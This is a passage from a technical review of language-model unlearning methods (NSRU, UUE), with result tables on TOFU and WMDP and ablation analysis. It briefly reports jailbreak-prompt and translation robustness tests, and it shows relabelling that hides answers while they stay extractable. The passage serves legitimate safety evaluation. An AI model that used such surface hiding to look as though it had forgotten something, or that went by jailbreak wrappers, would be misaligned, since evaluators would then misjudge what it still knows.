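Ju and colleagues trained adapters of rank 64 on the attention matrices in the last 16 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Besides forget quality and utility, they measured extraction strength, which *Learning What to Forget* defines precisely. For an answer of T tokens, *Learning What to Forget* (2026) takes the smallest number k of opening tokens after which the model completes the rest exactly, always choosing its most likely next token. The score is

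$$ES=1-\frac{k}{T}$$

If the model needs only the first two tokens of a ten-token answer to produce the rest, it scores 0.8. The test supplies the start of the original answer, so a model cannot pass just by opening with a refusal.

These are the results for the 5% forget set. Retain overlap is the share of the correct answers on the retain set that the model reproduces (ROUGE), and safe overlap compares its answers to forget-set questions with NSRU's safe answers:

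| Method | Forget quality | Extraction strength | Retain overlap | Utility | Safe overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 6.54 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.9569 | 0.9798 | 0.6256 | 0.0735 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.94 × 10⁻¹¹⁹ | 0.0291 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GradDiff | 1.94 × 10⁻¹¹⁹ | 0.0291 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO | 0.0878 | 0.0360 | 0.2314 | 0.0960 | 0.0923 |
| TRU | 7.77 × 10⁻¹¹⁷ | 0 | 0.4651 | 0.4845 | 0.3501 |
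| NSRU | 1.39 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0.9626 | 0.6863 | 0.4821 |

After NSRU, this test could not extract any of the original answers, and the model kept almost all the answers it was meant to retain. Utility rose above its starting value. The retained answers cannot explain this gain, because their overlap fell slightly, and the gain has no obvious connection with forgetting.

NSRU still failed forget quality, TOFU's own test of forgetting, by a wide margin. Its p-value corresponds to a gap of 0.265 between the distributions of truth ratios, down from 0.375 before unlearning, and a pass requires 0.135 or less. Ju and colleagues answer that forget quality doesn't capture the whole trade-off, since NPO passes with almost no utility. That is a fair point about NPO, but an extraction strength of zero doesn't mean the NSRU model resembles one that was never trained on the forgotten authors.

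The scores for gradient ascent and GradDiff are the lowest possible with 200 questions and mean that the two distributions do not overlap. The results for the 10% set include the same value, although that set has 400 questions and could give a p-value as low as about 10⁻²³⁹. The published 10% scores therefore seem to cover only half the questions. The results on that set were otherwise similar, with a retain overlap of 0.9640 and a utility of 0.6735.

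### How fair the comparison is

The baselines performed so badly that they are of little use for judging NSRU. Ju and colleagues mostly used the default settings in *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a shared software framework for unlearning research. It brings together 13 methods and 16 measures, which makes it easier for researchers to run the same tests, but one set of defaults cannot suit every model. Mekala and colleagues had preserved utility under both GradDiff and NPO with a retain loss by tuning them separately. They used the larger 10% set and an older Llama model.

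In NSRU's ablation, removing the safe answer from the loss leaves ascent and a retain term, which is GradDiff inside a projected adapter. That version had a utility of 0.6032 and a retain overlap of 0.9155, whereas the GradDiff baseline scored zero on both. The loss therefore doesn't always cause collapse, and some of NSRU's lead probably comes from settings and how it trains the weights.

Safe overlap also favours NSRU by design, because it gives higher scores to answers similar to those NSRU learned. A model that replied "I don't know" to every forget-set question would score poorly, even though that reply is acceptable. The measure is more useful for comparing versions of NSRU.

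### Results on WMDP

On WMDP, Ju and colleagues used Zephyr-7B and measured MMLU both overall and on harmless subjects close to the hazardous ones, such as genetics. The table gives accuracy:

| Unlearned subject and test | Before unlearning | Activation steering (RMU) | TRU | NSRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity: hazardous questions | 0.6355 | 0.2467 | 0.2624 | 0.2726 |
| Biosecurity: MMLU | 0.5772 | 0.2295 | 0.2797 | 0.5652 |
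| Biosecurity: nearby subjects | 0.6488 | 0.2299 | 0.3274 | 0.6388 |
| Cybersecurity: hazardous questions | 0.4469 | 0.2657 | 0.2748 | 0.2773 |
| Cybersecurity: MMLU | 0.5772 | 0.2295 | 0.3586 | 0.5749 |
| Cybersecurity: nearby subjects | 0.5533 | 0.2633 | 0.3200 | 0.5233 |

For biosecurity, NSRU brought accuracy on hazardous questions close to the 25% expected from guessing, while MMLU accuracy fell by only about one point. Accuracy fell by one point on related biology subjects, where collateral damage is most likely, and by three points on subjects related to cybersecurity.

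The baselines again look poorly tuned. In these experiments, RMU, the method introduced with WMDP, lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU accuracy to chance. In the ALTER experiments, both RMU and ALTER preserved nearly all of the same model's MMLU score while bringing its accuracy on hazardous questions close to chance. NSRU therefore does well on WMDP, but not much better than adapter methods that use no substitute answers.

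Ju and colleagues also translated the questions into Chinese, Spanish and Russian and wrapped them in three kinds of jailbreak prompt. Accuracy never rose above 26.55% on biosecurity or 29.54% on cybersecurity. These tests varied only the prompt, so they don't show whether compression or further training would restore the knowledge, as both did for some of the adapters in the previous section.

### Removing one part at a time

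The ablation, on TOFU's 5% set, is the most informative part of the work:

| Version | Forget quality | Extraction strength | Retain overlap | Utility | Safe overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full NSRU | 1.39 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 0.9626 | 0.6863 | 0.4821 |
| No push against the original answer | 3.08 × 10⁻¹² | 0.8304 | 0.9798 | 0.6271 | 0.8719 |
| No safe answer | 1.94 × 10⁻¹¹⁹ | 0 | 0.9155 | 0.6032 | 0 |
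| Safe answer without its explanation | 1.62 × 10⁻¹⁰⁸ | 0 | 0.8635 | 0.6356 | 0.0083 |
| No retain loss | 1.94 × 10⁻¹¹⁹ | 0 | 0.2965 | 0 | 0.3543 |
| Ordinary LoRA, no projection | 7.77 × 10⁻¹¹⁷ | 0 | 0.9016 | 0.6123 | 0.3560 |

Without the push against the original answer, NSRU becomes plain relabelling with a retain loss. By the usual outward signs, this version worked almost perfectly. The model imitated the safe answers better than any other version and reproduced the retained answers exactly as well as before. But when given the start of an original answer, it still completed most of it. Its score of 0.8304 means that it needed on average only the first sixth of the answer, which would be one or two words of "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a civil engineer". The gap in the truth-ratio test barely changed, from 0.375 to 0.365.

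This is unusually clear evidence that relabelling can hide an answer without removing it. The reason is probably that the safe answer starts differently from the original, so training teaches the model to begin differently but never gives it a different ending for "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a". Falsehoods like those in LUNE and AltPO supply different endings, so training on them might lower extraction strength even without a push. LUNE's published results do not include extraction strength. Mekala and colleagues found that AltPO without its push failed on forget quality, so replacing the ending with a falsehood is not enough to pass that test.

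Removing the safe answer had the reverse effect. Extraction strength was zero, but so was overlap with the safe answers. The original model had an overlap score of 0.0735 without ever seeing a safe answer, because almost any two English sentences share a few common words. A score of zero suggests that the model no longer wrote sentences in reply to forget-set questions, although it answered most retained questions correctly.

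The result for the version that kept the refusal but dropped its explanation is harder to understand. This version still learned a fluent refusal of about 35 words, yet its safe overlap was 0.0083, below the original model's. The push against the original answer must have overwhelmed the refusal, but it is unclear why including the explanation would prevent this.

The push may be stronger than necessary. When Ju and colleagues varied its weight, extraction strength stayed at zero at every setting, while safe overlap fell from 0.77 to 0.45 as the weight rose. A weaker push would apparently have removed the extractable answers just as well and left the model better at giving the chosen reply. A bounded push like AltPO's might do the same, but Ju and colleagues did not test one.

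### What the projection adds

Ordinary LoRA with the same three-part loss had a utility of 0.6123, slightly below the original model's 0.6256, and a retain overlap of 0.9016, about twice TRU's. Most of NSRU's lead over the other methods therefore remains without the projection. Adding the projection raises retain overlap by six points and utility by seven.

The projection also had a large effect on the forget set. The gap in the truth-ratio test was 199/200 with ordinary LoRA and 53/200 with the projection. Ascent through an ordinary adapter had moved the truth ratios almost completely away from the retrained model's. The projection made the change smaller by blocking part of the input, which in this case brought the model closer to the retrained one. Limiting an update to protect retained data can therefore also reduce excessive forgetting.

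Raising the rank from 8 to 128 hardly affected retain overlap or utility and slightly improved imitation of the safe answers. This agrees with LUNE's result that a moderate rank is enough. The choice of which matrices to adapt affected forgetting more than rank did. With adapters on the query matrices alone, utility was higher, at 0.7042, but some answers remained extractable (extraction strength 0.0415). Only adapters on all four attention matrices raised forget quality above 10⁻¹⁰.

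The main experiments don't include full fine-tuning, although the same loss could have been used to train all the weights, with or without a projection. The experiments can therefore show what projection adds to LoRA, but not whether LoRA was a better choice than training all the weights.

### A dense update and a low-rank one

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* comes closer to such a test because it solves nearly the same problem with and without a limit on rank. Its method, UUE, inserts a square matrix after the feed-forward networks in several middle layers. The matrix starts as the identity, so it changes nothing at first. The low-rank variant, UUE-L, restricts the change in that matrix to a product of two thin matrices.

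Neither version uses substitute answers. For each hidden vector h from the forget set, UUE first finds an addition δ that makes the original answer more likely. It then trains the inserted matrix to send h towards −(h + δ), the point opposite the one that favours the answer. If $H_F$ contains the hidden vectors, $A_F$ the points h + δ, and E the change to the matrix, the problem is

$$\min_{E=EN}\;\lVert (I+E)H_F+A_F\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert E\rVert^2$$

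This loss has a minimum, unlike one that simply pushes the vectors away. The condition E = EN restricts the change to directions in which the retained vectors are weak. N plays the same part as P in NSRU, but UUE selects the directions differently. It computes $H_RH_R^{\top}$ from the retained vectors and admits only directions whose eigenvalues are below a threshold γ, which guarantees

$$\lVert EH_R\rVert\le\sqrt{\gamma}\,\lVert E\rVert$$

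With γ at 0.01, the total change to the retained vectors is at most a tenth of the size of the update. A looser threshold of 0.1 did not increase forgetting on Phi-1.5 but lowered utility from 0.5204 to 0.5039. Removing the projection substantially harmed utility and retained answers, and it also lowered forget quality.

UUE finds the whole update in a single calculation, whereas UUE-L has to approach it by gradient descent. At a width of 4096 and a rank of 32, UUE-L trains only 1.6% as many values per layer as the dense update contains. The results were nevertheless very similar:

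| Test | Before unlearning | UUE (dense) | UUE-L (low-rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU 1%, Phi-1.5: forget quality / utility | 0.0030 / 0.521 | 0.0541 / 0.520 | 0.0415 / 0.529 |
| TOFU 1%, Llama-2-7B: forget quality / utility | 0.0005 / 0.627 | 0.0268 / 0.614 | 0.0198 / 0.615 |
| TOFU 5%, Phi-1.5: forget quality / utility | 3.0 × 10⁻¹³ / 0.521 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ / 0.500 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ / 0.506 |
| TOFU 5%, Llama-2-7B: forget quality / utility | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ / 0.634 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ / 0.579 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ / 0.587 |
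| WMDP biosecurity, Phi-1.5: hazardous / MMLU | 0.533 / 0.439 | 0.405 / 0.416 | 0.418 / 0.413 |
| WMDP biosecurity, Zephyr-7B: hazardous / MMLU | 0.645 / 0.608 | 0.370 / 0.487 | 0.358 / 0.493 |

Only the dense version on Phi-1.5 passed the forgetting test, narrowly, with a value of 0.0541. The low-rank version failed with 0.0415, but the gaps behind the two values differ by less than one fortieth. The low-rank version had slightly higher utility in all four TOFU tests. On WMDP, the dense version did slightly better on Phi-1.5 and slightly worse on Zephyr-7B.

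The rank of the update therefore made little difference when the loss and the projection were held fixed. The comparison is limited because the two versions also find the update differently. In addition, the dense version changes only one added matrix per selected layer and leaves every original weight frozen, so it is not full fine-tuning.

The low rank also saved little time. On TOFU's 1% set with Phi-1.5, calculating the dense update took only 5.5% of UUE's running time. Almost all the rest was spent finding the retained directions and the vectors h + δ, which both versions need.

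UUE's answers also show the drawback of unlearning without a substitute answer. When asked where one invented author was born, the model wrote "I can't reliably the birthplace." Other answers broke off in the middle of a name. These answers did not reveal the forgotten facts, but a developer would still have to train the model to reply in complete sentences.
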